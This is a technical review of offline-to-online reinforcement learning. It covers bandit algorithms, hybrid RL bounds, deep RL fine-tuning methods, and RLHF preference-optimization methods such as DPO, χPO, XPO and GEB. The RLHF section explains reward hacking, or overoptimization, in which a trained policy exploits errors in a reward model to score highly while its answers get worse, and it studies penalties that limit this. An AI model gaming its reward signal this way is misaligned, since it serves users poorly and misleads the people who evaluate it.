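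They also simulated choosing between programs that predict which ads people will click, using real data from an advertising company. One program had selected ads 30,000 times, and the learner could keep it or try six others. When one of the others was better, LCB earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds, but UCB earned more over 300,000. When none was better, LCB earned more over both periods. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO came close to the better of the two in every case. Choosing the program that predicted best on held-out records of the 30,000 selections did consistently worse than these methods. Those records contained only ads that the old program had chosen, so they were a poor test of how the others would choose.

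### Which records reduce exploration

In OTO's bound, the learner also needs one fewer online observation to rule out a worse arm for each record of that arm in the log. Records of the best arm don't lower the bound, because pulling the best arm adds no regret.

A large log can therefore help little if it leaves out some arms. Suppose there are 20 arms and 2,000 online rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret is about 200 with no log, about 141 with unlimited data on only ten arms, and about 20 with 200,000 records spread evenly over all 20 arms.

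*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) finds the same division in decision processes. The log should cover the best policy if only the final policy matters, but if regret during learning matters, it should cover the suboptimal policies so that the learner doesn't have to try them. With N₀ recorded and N₁ online samples, the log multiplies the regret bound by √(N₁/(N₀/C + N₁)), where C measures how poorly the log covers the suboptimal policies. For example, with 300,000 recorded samples, 10,000 online samples and C = 10, the log halves the bound.

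A learner can benefit from a log that covers only part of the process. Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, add the log to the data of an optimistic algorithm. Their regret bound has one term for the part of the process that the log covers well and one for the rest. It holds for every way of dividing the process like this, including the best one, which the algorithm doesn't need to know. The algorithm therefore explores mainly where the log has gaps.

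When arms share features, the learner can also use records of one arm to learn about others. In *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026) extend OTO to this case with LinOtO, an algorithm whose regret depends on the number of features instead of the number of arms. Its budget includes nothing for future rounds, so it usually starts with LCB and explores after building up a surplus. They tested it on 100 arms with 20 features and a log of 100 records, none of the best arm. Over 1,000 rounds its regret stayed close to that of pure LCB, but over 8,000 it leveled off as UCB's did. LinOtO's guarantee against the behavior policy assumes that the number of records of each arm was fixed before the log was collected.

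### When combining both kinds of learning helps

OTO has to earn reward while it learns. Other researchers ask how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best. In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) give the learner a reference policy that it can run at any time, instead of a fixed log. One option is to run only that policy and apply a pessimistic algorithm to the results, which takes on the order of H³SC*/ε² episodes for small ε. Here C* measures how poorly the reference policy covers the best one, as in Rashidinejad and colleagues' work. Another option is to ignore the reference policy and explore optimistically, which takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes.

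One might expect a mixture to do better than either, but Xie and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least order

H³S × min(C*, A)/ε²

episodes in the worst case. With ten actions and C* = 3, running the reference policy takes about 30 percent as many episodes as exploring from scratch. With C* = 50, exploring takes a fifth as many as running the reference policy. No mixture improves on the better of the two by more than constants and logarithms.

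The proof uses a hard case in which the reference policy chooses at random among C* actions in each state, one of which is the best. The learner can ignore all other actions, but it still has to try each of these C*, and no other method does that more efficiently than the reference policy.

Mixing optimism and pessimism can help if the reference policy is good only for the first part of each episode. Xie and colleagues' algorithm HOOVI follows the reference policy up to step h, then explores optimistically. Once it has learned the later steps, it uses pessimism to plan the earlier ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound is about a fifth of the bound for exploring from scratch when there are 20 steps and ten actions, the reference policy covers the first 18 steps, and the coverage coefficient is 2.

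Every run of the reference policy counts as an episode in this model. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) counts only online episodes and not logged ones, so combining offline and online data can help more. In its example, the agent starts each episode by moving to one of two states. In the first, the best action is only slightly better than the others, so finding it takes order 1/ε² trials, but the log already contains them. In the second, a few trials of each of the three actions would be enough, but the log contains only one action.

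| Method | Result, ignoring constants | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Loses √ε | 0.1 |
| Online only | Needs 1/ε² episodes | 10,000 |
| Log and online | Needs 1/ε^(8/5) episodes | 1,600 |

The FTPedel algorithm directs its exploration to the important parts of the process that are missing from the log. Even with a useless log, it needs essentially no more episodes than the best known online method of its kind.

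FTPedel also guarantees that the policy it returns is within ε of the best. A pessimistic offline learner often cannot guarantee this, because even when its policy is good, the logged data may not be enough to rule out a better policy outside the log. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano show that the guarantee requires data on the alternatives too, though clearly bad ones need little. Ruling out a policy that is worse by 0.5 takes about 1/2,500 as much data as ruling out one that is worse by 0.01.

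### Exploring without a bonus

A good log can also make explicit optimism unnecessary. This matters in large problems, where computing a bonus for every action can be intractable. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, use an algorithm called Hy-Q that has neither a bonus nor a penalty:

1. In each state, take the action with the highest estimated value, and record what happens.
2. Estimate all the values again by regression on the log and all the online data, working backward from the last step.
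3. Repeat.

Suppose an agent can go left to a room where every action gives a reward of 1, or right to a room where one of two actions gives 1 and the other gives 0. The log covers only the left room. The agent is told that one action on the right gives 1 but not which, so both rooms look equally good. An offline learner that breaks the tie by going right may pick the wrong action forever. Hy-Q makes that mistake only once, because it receives a reward of 0 and corrects its estimate.

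Hy-Q needs neither a bonus nor a penalty. A log that covers a good policy limits how much Hy-Q underestimates that policy. When Hy-Q overestimates its own policy, the agent visits the states whose values are too high, and the new data corrects them. Once its estimates are accurate along its own path, its policy is about as good as any policy the log covers.

Over T episodes, Hy-Q's regret against any covered policy grows as √T, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how poorly the log covers that policy. The log has to keep a substantial weight in every regression, because if its share shrank as online data accumulated, the agent could forget what it had learned about the good policy. With neural networks and 100,000 recorded transitions, Hy-Q learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for that game.

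Hy-Q loses this protection if the log covers no good policy. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano point out that its guarantee can then be much worse than an ordinary online learner's. Tan and Xu avoid the problem by keeping the optimism.

### Logs from a different environment

All these results assume that the log comes from the environment where the learner will act. A retailer's records of old products may be a poor guide to a new one, and a learner that relies fully on them can keep making the same mistake.

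*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies processes whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions, with unknown weights. Its algorithm keeps two confidence regions for the weights, one based only on online data and one that also uses the log. The algorithm allows for a known limit Δ on how far the weights may have shifted, and plans optimistically using only weights that lie in both regions. A misleading log therefore can't make the regret bound worse than that of online learning alone.

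The log improves the order of the bound only if it is large and the shift is small. If the log covers every direction well, it must contain more episodes than the N the learner will play online, and the shift Δ must be below about 1/√N, ignoring other factors. For 10,000 online episodes, that limit is 0.01, and regret grows only with the logarithm of N if the log has 100 million episodes and the shift is at most 0.0001. If coverage is weaker, the permitted shift is proportionally smaller. Zhang and Sinclair also advise against pessimism when processing the log, since the best policy in the old environment may be bad in the new one.

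The total size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it affects the learner's choices. In *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that even a learner that knows the old environment exactly can have regret of order min(ρT, √(dT)) over T rounds, where ρ limits the size of the shift and d is the number of features. With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, if the shift can be as large as 0.1, the worst-case order is √(dT), or about 450, the same as with no log. If the shift is at most 0.01, the lower bound is about 100.

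Han and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each direction of feature space. The retailer might trust its old records on how customers respond to price but not on which colors they like. For each action, the algorithm calculates two upper confidence bounds, one from online data alone and one that also includes the log, and uses the lower. If the limits are valid, the log can reduce exploration in the directions that have stayed stable, and the learner explores the others as if it had no log.

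## Fine-tuning offline policies online in deep reinforcement learning

OTO uses valid confidence intervals to determine when the risk of exploring is acceptable. Deep networks lack such intervals, so designers need other ways to relax pessimism during fine-tuning, when a policy trained offline continues learning online. Performance often drops sharply at first because the critic's values are on the wrong scale, and learning often stalls later because the policy avoids unfamiliar actions.

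In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems by fine-tuning CQL on four simulated robot tasks. When they stopped mixing offline data into the training batches, success usually fell sharply at the start. In further runs without offline data, removing CQL's penalty gave final success that was as good or better on all four tasks, so the penalty had been limiting later improvement.

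*Fine-tuning Offline Policies with Optimistic Action Selection* (Sobol Mark, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) presented an early remedy for stalling. The method kept the pessimistic training objective online but had the agent favor actions with higher estimated values. The paper reported 56 percent more return on average than alternative approaches.

### Cal-QL and the scale of the values

Values that are uniformly too low do no harm offline, but online the critic also learns from new returns, which are on the true scale. Suppose the pretrained policy's action is worth 0.80, but CQL estimates it at 0.20. The agent then tries another action and gets a return of 0.40. The critic now rates the worse action higher, so the policy switches to it, and the agent has to relearn what it knew. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this in a task where a simulated robot moves an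 object. CQL's values jumped when fine-tuning began, and performance recovered only as the values reached their true range.

Their remedy is to stop pushing values down once they fall below the value of a reference policy, usually the behavior policy. Cal-QL changes one part of CQL's penalty:

α × (average of max(Q, V_ref) over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

V_ref is the reference policy's value in that state, which the algorithm can estimate from recorded returns. When Q is below V_ref, lowering it further doesn't reduce the penalty. If the behavior policy is worth 0.50 in the example, the estimate should settle near 0.50 instead of 0.20, and an action worth 0.40 no longer looks better. An action worth 0.60 could still displace the better one for a while.

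Nakamoto and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting regret in each round into two parts:

(best value − estimated value) + (estimated value − current policy's true value)

Pessimism keeps the second part small. Calibration limits the first part, because an estimate that is at least V_ref can fall below the best value by no more than V_ref does.

They tested the method on 11 tasks, with scores out of 100. The last column shows regret averaged over fine-tuning, where 1 is the worst possible.

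| Method | Before fine-tuning | After | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL offline, no penalty online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Optimistic action selection (ten tasks) | 44 | 45 | 0.54 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Dropping the penalty at the switch to online training worked worse than keeping it, even though the runs without it still used offline data. Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks. It helped most with narrow datasets, such as one collected by a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. With more varied data, CQL's value estimates were already about right, and the two methods behaved similarly.

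Later results suggest that the scale of the values is only part of the problem. When Cho and colleagues fine-tuned without offline data, Cal-QL reduced the early drop in performance on two maze tasks but not consistently elsewhere. In the same study, penalizing the critic for moving away from its pretrained values slowed the change in values, but performance still collapsed. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead pretrains only the actor and starts a new critic online. In its tests, the values from a critic pretrained offline remained too low, while a new critic estimated the current policy's values more accurately.

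### Staying near the pretrained policy for a while

Cho and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR, restrains the actor instead. It maximizes

average Q under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_off),

where π_off is the pretrained policy. This is behavior regularization with a different reference policy and a weight β that falls steadily to zero. The policy can therefore move gradually toward actions with higher estimated values, while the critic learns from new data and keeps a small CQL penalty.

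The regret bound for this plan includes the number of anchored steps multiplied by the pretrained policy's shortfall from the best policy, so long anchoring raises the bound more when the pretrained policy is poor. The experimental results were consistent with this. ANCHOR had the best average final success on six tasks and much smaller early drops. Fixing β kept the early drop small but reduced final success on some tasks. With no anchor, performance collapsed early on all three tasks tested. ANCHOR's protection made less difference when the pretrained policy was weak. When the task was to move a ball with a simulated hand, pretraining had achieved almost nothing, and neither ANCHOR nor the other methods improved final performance. ANCHOR also failed to improve on the pretrained policy in a very large maze.

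### One policy to explore and another to use

An exploration bonus can make the agent try unfamiliar actions, but it also changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, avoid this conflict by training two policies, in a method called offline-to-online-to-offline learning (OOO):

1. Train an exploration policy on the offline data, with a bonus for novelty added to the task reward.
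2. Let this policy act online, and continue training it in the same way.
3. When the online steps run out, train a new policy from scratch on all the data, using a pessimistic algorithm and only the task reward.
4. Deploy the new policy.

In their illustration, the dataset shows a path over a wall to an apple worth 1, but a shorter path goes under the wall. Without a bonus, the agent stays near the recorded path. With a bonus of roughly 5/√n, where n counts visits, it explores widely and sometimes reaches the apple by the shorter path. But after 25 visits, the bonus is still about as large as the apple's reward, so the exploration policy gains little by going to the apple. A pessimistic policy trained on the same data without the bonus takes the path under the wall.

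OOO can be combined with Cal-QL or with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that learns values only from recorded actions. On six tasks with a robot hand or a robot arm in a kitchen, OOO raised IQL's average score from 66.7 to 84.3. It raised Cal-QL's from 65.6 to 75.0 after a shorter fine-tuning period, although two of the three kitchen scores fell. The gain was larger when the data were incomplete. In a hammering task whose demonstrations stopped before the hammer hit the nail, OOO raised IQL's score from 6 to 104.

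Waiting for the bonus to disappear would not have solved the problem, because it stayed well above zero in both tasks examined and grew in one. The last step also needs real pessimism, because the learner is offline again. With TD3, which is only mildly pessimistic, the values exploded and the final policy failed. Training a second policy takes extra computation but no further interaction.

### Optimistic labels for old data

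Sometimes the old data contain no rewards for the new task. A robot may have records of walking through a maze, for example, but not know where the new goal is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, fill in the missing rewards optimistically. Their algorithm, ExPLORe, repeats four steps:

1. Act, and record the reward.
2. Update a model that predicts rewards from online experience.
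3. Label every old record with the predicted reward plus a novelty bonus, which is large for states and actions unlike those met online.
4. Train the policy on the old and new data together.

At first, the agent gives high reward labels to states in the old data that it has not visited, so it goes to them. If it finds no reward there, the labels fall and it moves on. An ordinary exploration bonus applies only to states the agent has already reached online, whereas these labels can draw it toward states that appear only in the old data.

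On maze and robot-hand tasks, ExPLORe learned almost as fast as the same algorithm with the true rewards. The gap was larger when the robot worked from camera images. Labels without the bonus left much more of the mazes unexplored. On the hand tasks, labels without it worked nearly as well, because the researchers periodically reset the reward model, which itself caused some exploration.

How well ExPLORe works depends on what the old data cover. When the researchers deleted all records near the goal, ExPLORe succeeded only after they added a bonus to the online data as well as the old data. When they instead deleted every movement toward the goal, ExPLORe still learned, while the version with true rewards failed.

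### HiP3 and the choice among several balances

These methods all use one balance between optimism and pessimism at a time, or one for each of two policies. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains many policies offline with different balances and chooses among them online. An experiment in which no single balance suited every task motivated this method, called HiP3.

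The researchers trained pools of policies on four datasets from HalfCheetah and Hopper. From each pool they took the policy with the highest predicted return, which they call optimistic, and the one with the lowest predicted uncertainty, which they call pessimistic. They fine-tuned each for 100,000 steps on the original task and on a new one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different reward weights.

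| Dataset | Same task, optimistic | Same task, pessimistic | New task, optimistic | New task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy did better on every original task, and the optimistic policy did better on every new task, though one of the new-task results was almost a tie. A plausible reason is that the pessimistic policy stays where the learned model was confident, and this confidence is less useful once the environment changes. An "optimistic" policy here is one that gives little weight to uncertainty, without the bonus for uncertainty that UCB adds.

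HiP3 measures predicted return and uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks, as MOPO does. MOPO's penalty fixes the balance between them in advance, whereas HiP3 treats return and certainty as separate objectives. It converts the uncertainty u into a certainty score, e^(−u/1.5), which falls from 1 to 0.37 as u rises from 0 to 1.5. The offline stage has three steps:

1. Train the ensemble on the dataset.
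2. Set five target ratios of return to certainty, from 9:1 to 1:9, and train a policy for each. If a policy is off target, improve whichever objective is too low. Otherwise, update it in a direction that lowers neither.
3. Search around each target for further policies, and keep the best 100, preferring those that no other policy beats on both objectives.

The online stage begins with one trial run of each policy on the new task, after which HiP3 keeps the best five. At every step, a bandit algorithm called LinUCB then picks the policy that will act, using the score

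predicted reward of policy k in state s + ω √(sᵀ A_k⁻¹ s).

The matrix A_k summarizes the states in which policy k has acted, and ω sets the size of the bonus. The bonus has the same form as PEVI's penalty in the linear case, but LinUCB adds it rather than subtracting it. HiP3 therefore chooses between policies optimistically, even when the policy it picks is pessimistic. It updates only the policy that acts, using real data and short simulated runs.

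These are the average scores over 12 datasets, with 100,000 online steps:

| Method | Same task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 41.6 | 29.2 |
| IQL | 49.8 | 33.7 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| MBPO, no offline data | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |

HiP3 had the best score on seven of the original tasks and nine of the new ones. But MBPO, which learned from scratch, also beat Cal-QL on average, so much of HiP3's lead over Cal-QL may come from using a learned model. A version of HiP3 with only one policy averaged 64.0 on the new tasks, so the pool of policies accounts for about 13 of the 18 points by which HiP3 beat MBPO there. On a harder set of six changed tasks, HiP3 averaged 66.1, compared with 52.9 for the best of five recent alternatives.

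In another test, which replaced the target ratios with five fixed weightings of return and certainty, the average on four new tasks fell from 82.1 to 62.6. Fixed weights can miss useful compromises. If two policies score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two objectives and a third scores (0.45, 0.45), the third never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The test does not isolate this effect, because the version with fixed weights used its five policies directly, while HiP3 chose its five from a larger pool.

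HiP3 also gains extra experience from its trial runs. Running 100 policies for up to 500 steps each can take 50,000 steps, which are not counted in the 100,000-step budget. However, ranking the policies from offline data instead lowered the four-task average only to 78.4, so the trial runs explain little of HiP3's lead.

The bandit learns only from immediate rewards. This suits running robots, which earn reward at every step, but it could undervalue a policy that walks down an unrewarded corridor to reach a better room. Performance with HiP3 still drops early on. In 24 runs, it took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and 38,000 in the slowest run. On four of the original tasks, the average drop was 7.9, compared with 3.4 for Cal-QL.

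### Whether one schedule works everywhere

No fixed way of relaxing pessimism has won on every task. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the better choice depends on whether the pretrained policy earns more than the average run in the dataset. They compared methods that preserve the policy, for example by collecting 5,000 steps with it before the first update, with methods that draw half of each training batch from the offline data. These are the results in 63 combinations of pretraining method, dataset and task:

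| Which is better at the start | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Reusing the data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset | 1 | 3 | 19 |

Their rule correctly predicted 45 of the 63 outcomes and predicted the opposite winner in three. Where the pretrained policy was better, keeping the offline penalty beat the 5,000-step warm-up in only 5 of 32 cases, all with a policy that was already nearly optimal. Where the dataset was better, resetting the pretrained networks and learning again with the offline data gave better results in 13 of 23 cases.

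A designer can also use early results to choose which policy to fine-tune. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, pretrain 16 policies with four algorithms and several settings. After each round of fine-tuning, they fit a line to the chosen policy's recent scores to forecast its future performance. They then fine-tune the policy whose forecast has the highest upper confidence bound. With a million online steps, this averaged 82.3, where 100 is the best result any of the 16 could have reached. Spending all the steps on one randomly chosen policy averaged 64.3, and dividing them equally among the policies averaged 63.1. The method did less well on tasks such as Ant, where fine-tuning brought no visible improvement for a long time, because it could use up its steps trying every policy before any improved.

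## Bonuses, penalties and human labels in language-model preference training

Developers also build a chatbot by refining a pretrained policy, but no environment supplies its reward. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare answers and train the model on those choices.

### From comparisons to a policy

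Theorists usually treat RLHF as a contextual bandit. The prompt x is the state, a complete answer a is the action, and each prompt is a separate episode. Training starts from a reference model π_ref, usually one that developers have already trained to copy example answers. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Draw two answers to each prompt from π_ref, and ask a person which is better.
2. Fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r̂(x, a), so that the scores predict people's choices as well as possible.
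3. Train the policy π to maximize the average of r̂ under π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Step 2 relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to prefer either answer. If they differ by 1, the person prefers the answer with the higher reward 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95 percent of the time. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change them.

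Step 3 is behavior regularization with the reference model as the behavior policy, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref × e^(r̂/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this formula in reverse. It writes the reward as

r(x, a) = β ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + a constant for the prompt

and inserts this into the Bradley–Terry model. The constant cancels, so DPO can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

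The epistemic uncertainty here is about what people prefer, while the coin flip between two equally good answers is aleatoric.

### How training exploits errors in the reward model

During training, the reward model's scores often keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) attribute this to poor coverage. The reward model is accurate on answers like those the reference model gives, but the policy drifts toward other answers, including some that the reward model scores too high. This is the spurious correlation that Jin and colleagues described in offline learning.

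The KL penalty in step 3 is the usual defense. It is a kind of pessimism that keeps the policy near answers people have compared. Like the other distance penalties that Buckman and colleagues studied, it does not shrink as labels accumulate. Huang and colleagues argue that it also measures the wrong distance. They measure coverage by

C = average under π of π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x).

The reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most √C times its typical error on the reference model's answers, up to a constant factor. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000 and the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the reference model gives that answer once in a million tries, the KL divergence doubles to 13.8, but the limit on the error becomes about 32 times as large.

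Huang and colleagues therefore add C itself to the penalty. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, C is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO by replacing ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, then with the KL penalty alone, the policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to e^10, or about 22,000. With the extra penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11.

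They illustrate the difference with four possible answers to one prompt. With 100 comparisons, the numbers are:

| Answer | Share under π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First rare answer | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Second rare answer | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The learner is told that one rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. In about 13 percent of datasets, neither appears among the 200 recorded answers. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the table shows what happens if the learner picks the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the policy from the KL penalty alone gives the worthless second rare answer 60 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.20. χPO gives the familiar answer 93 percent of the time and earns 0.47. With the best β for each method, the KL penalty earns about 0.08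 less than always giving the familiar answer, and χPO about 0.02 less. In a more elaborate version of the example, no β gives the KL penalty a guarantee comparable to χPO's.

The example also reproduces a puzzling side effect of DPO, which can lower the probability of preferred answers as well as rejected ones. The familiar answer falls from 50 to 40 percent and the "other" answer from 49 percent to almost nothing, because their probability has moved to an answer that nobody compared.

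With n comparisons, χPO's loss relative to any chosen policy is at most of order √(C/n), where C now measures how well the reference model covers that policy. This bound requires a well-chosen β. The penalty adds a bias of order βC, and overoptimization leaves an error of order 1/(βn), so a larger β increases the bias but reduces this error. The best β depends on C, which the designer doesn't know. A default β of order 1/√n gives a bound of C/√n instead. For C = 16 and 10,000 comparisons, the two bounds are 0.04 and 0.16, but both omit a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

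The guarantee also requires preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can describe their choices. Theorists then look for a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for such preferences, good coverage of the best policy is not enough to find such a policy, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

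They tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter model to write summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred that model's summaries to a baseline's, averaged over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
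| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row shows the usual setting for DPO, where the difference is within the margin of error. χPO helped when training ran too long or the penalty was too weak, though its win rate also fell after four epochs with β = 0.05.

### Imitation as a pessimistic reward model

Many developers add a simpler safeguard to DPO by continuing to train the model to imitate good answers while it learns from comparisons. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this imitation is a form of pessimism. The paper starts from a contest between the policy and an adversary, similar to the one between actor and critic in ATAC. The adversary chooses a reward model that fits people's choices well but gives the policy a low average reward. If an answer scores highly only because nobody has compared it with anything, the adversary can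 lower its score without fitting the data any worse.

Under mild conditions, solving this contest is equivalent to minimizing the DPO loss plus an imitation loss. The imitation loss is a positive constant times the average of −ln π(a | x) over answers that the data cover well, which in practice can be the answers people preferred.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives a and b equally often. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a person preferred a to b, so the DPO loss is

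ln(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β).

This loss reaches its minimum of 0 when π(b) = 0, provided π(a) is above 0. Because c appears in no comparison, a policy that gives a half the time and c half the time has the same loss as one that always gives a, even though c is the worst answer. Adding the imitation loss −ln π(a) makes "always give a" the only solution. Changing the weight of DPO's KL penalty could not do this, because that weight only changes how strongly each comparison affects the policy. The imitation loss also changes the direction in which the policy moves.

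Liu and colleagues prove that the loss relative to a well-covered policy shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also report better results than with DPO alone for two chatbots in the Zephyr series. Huang and colleagues object that such proofs assume a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. The policies that a language model with a fixed architecture can represent do not form such a set. Without convexity, imitation loses its general guarantee and fails on the four-answer problem. This objection does not contradict the experimental improvements.

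### One term with two signs

In online RLHF, people label new answers after each round of training, so they can correct a reward model that overrates some answers. But the policy usually explores only through its own randomness. If the reference model almost never gives the best answer, people may never see it.

Two algorithms from 2024 encourage exploration with a bonus: Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) and Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO). The bonus is the imitation term with its sign reversed. Offline, the learner maximizes

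fit to the comparisons + αβ × average of ln π(a | x) over reference answers,

and online it maximizes

fit to the comparisons − αβ × average of ln π(a | x) over reference answers.

The fit is the average log-probability that DPO gives to people's choices, and α sets the strength of the extra term. XPO takes the average over answers from the reference model. VPO, which has offline and online versions, uses a fixed distribution of calibration answers, which can be the reference model's own.

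The sign changes because this term measures how much reward the learner believes it can get. Under a reward model r, let V(r) be the highest possible value of the average reward minus the KL penalty. In DPO's formula for the reward, the constant for each prompt is exactly this highest value for that prompt. Because adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, the designer can require the reference answers to have an average score of 0. Averaging DPO's formula over those answers then gives

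V(r) = −β × average of ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)).

The reference model is fixed, so training can change only the part with ln π. An optimist favors reward models with a high V(r) and adds αV(r) to the objective, which gives the minus sign. A pessimist subtracts αV(r), which gives the plus sign.

For example, suppose the reference model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. V is 0 if the policy matches these frequencies, and 0.37β if it gives each answer half the time. V also rises if the policy stops giving the rare answer. The term therefore rewards or penalizes any departure from the reference model, and the labels have to determine the direction of that departure.

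Huang and colleagues find it surprising that XPO has a guarantee for general sets of policies, without the convexity that the offline version needs.

### Are the bonuses really optimistic?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, question whether such bonuses lead to exploration. They call a bonus optimistic if it raises an answer's probability more when the reference model gives that answer less often. They use this rarity in place of a direct measure of uncertainty, which takes too much computation for a large language model.

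They prove that adding V(r) itself as a bonus under the usual KL penalty doesn't change the policies the learner ends up with. This is because the scores contain an arbitrary constant. Unless something fixes it, the reward model can raise V(r) by adding the same number to every score, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy. With several other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy toward answers that the reference model already gives often.

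As Li and colleagues acknowledge, XPO and VPO do meet the condition in the form their designers implemented, but only with the KL penalty. The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is a family that includes both and also works with other penalties. Li and colleagues tested three new versions, which, with the KL penalty, average −π(a | x), 1/π(a | x) and arctanh(1 − π(a | x)), respectively, over reference answers.

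Their condition doesn't guarantee that a bonus encourages rare answers, because it compares different reference models while holding the policy fixed. If a reference model gives its two answers 90 and 10 percent of the time, and the policy still equals it, the 1/π bonus is 2. The bonus rises to 2.9 if the policy gives the rare answer 5 percent of the time and falls to 1.6 if the policy gives it 20 percent of the time. The 1/π bonus therefore discourages the rare answer at the start, even though it meets the condition. The −π bonus encourages it.

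In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds, with a reward model standing in for the human labelers. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model, with the KL penalty:

| Bonus | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| V(r), as in the theory | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
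| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, −π | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.7% | 75.0% |

The new bonuses beat DPO by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. But SELM, another earlier method, implements the same bonus as XPO, and their results still differ by about 2 points on each model, so differences of this size may come from other details of training. Li and colleagues also apply the new bonuses only to rejected answers, so that the preferred ones do not lose probability. Some of the gain may come from this further reduction in the probability of rejected answers.

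A test on mathematics gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that the original model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, so that correct answers to the rest were rare. A program checked the answers. After training, they measured the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

| Test | DPO | GEB, −π | GEB, 1/π | GEB, arctanh |
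|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% | 29.5% | 29.4% |

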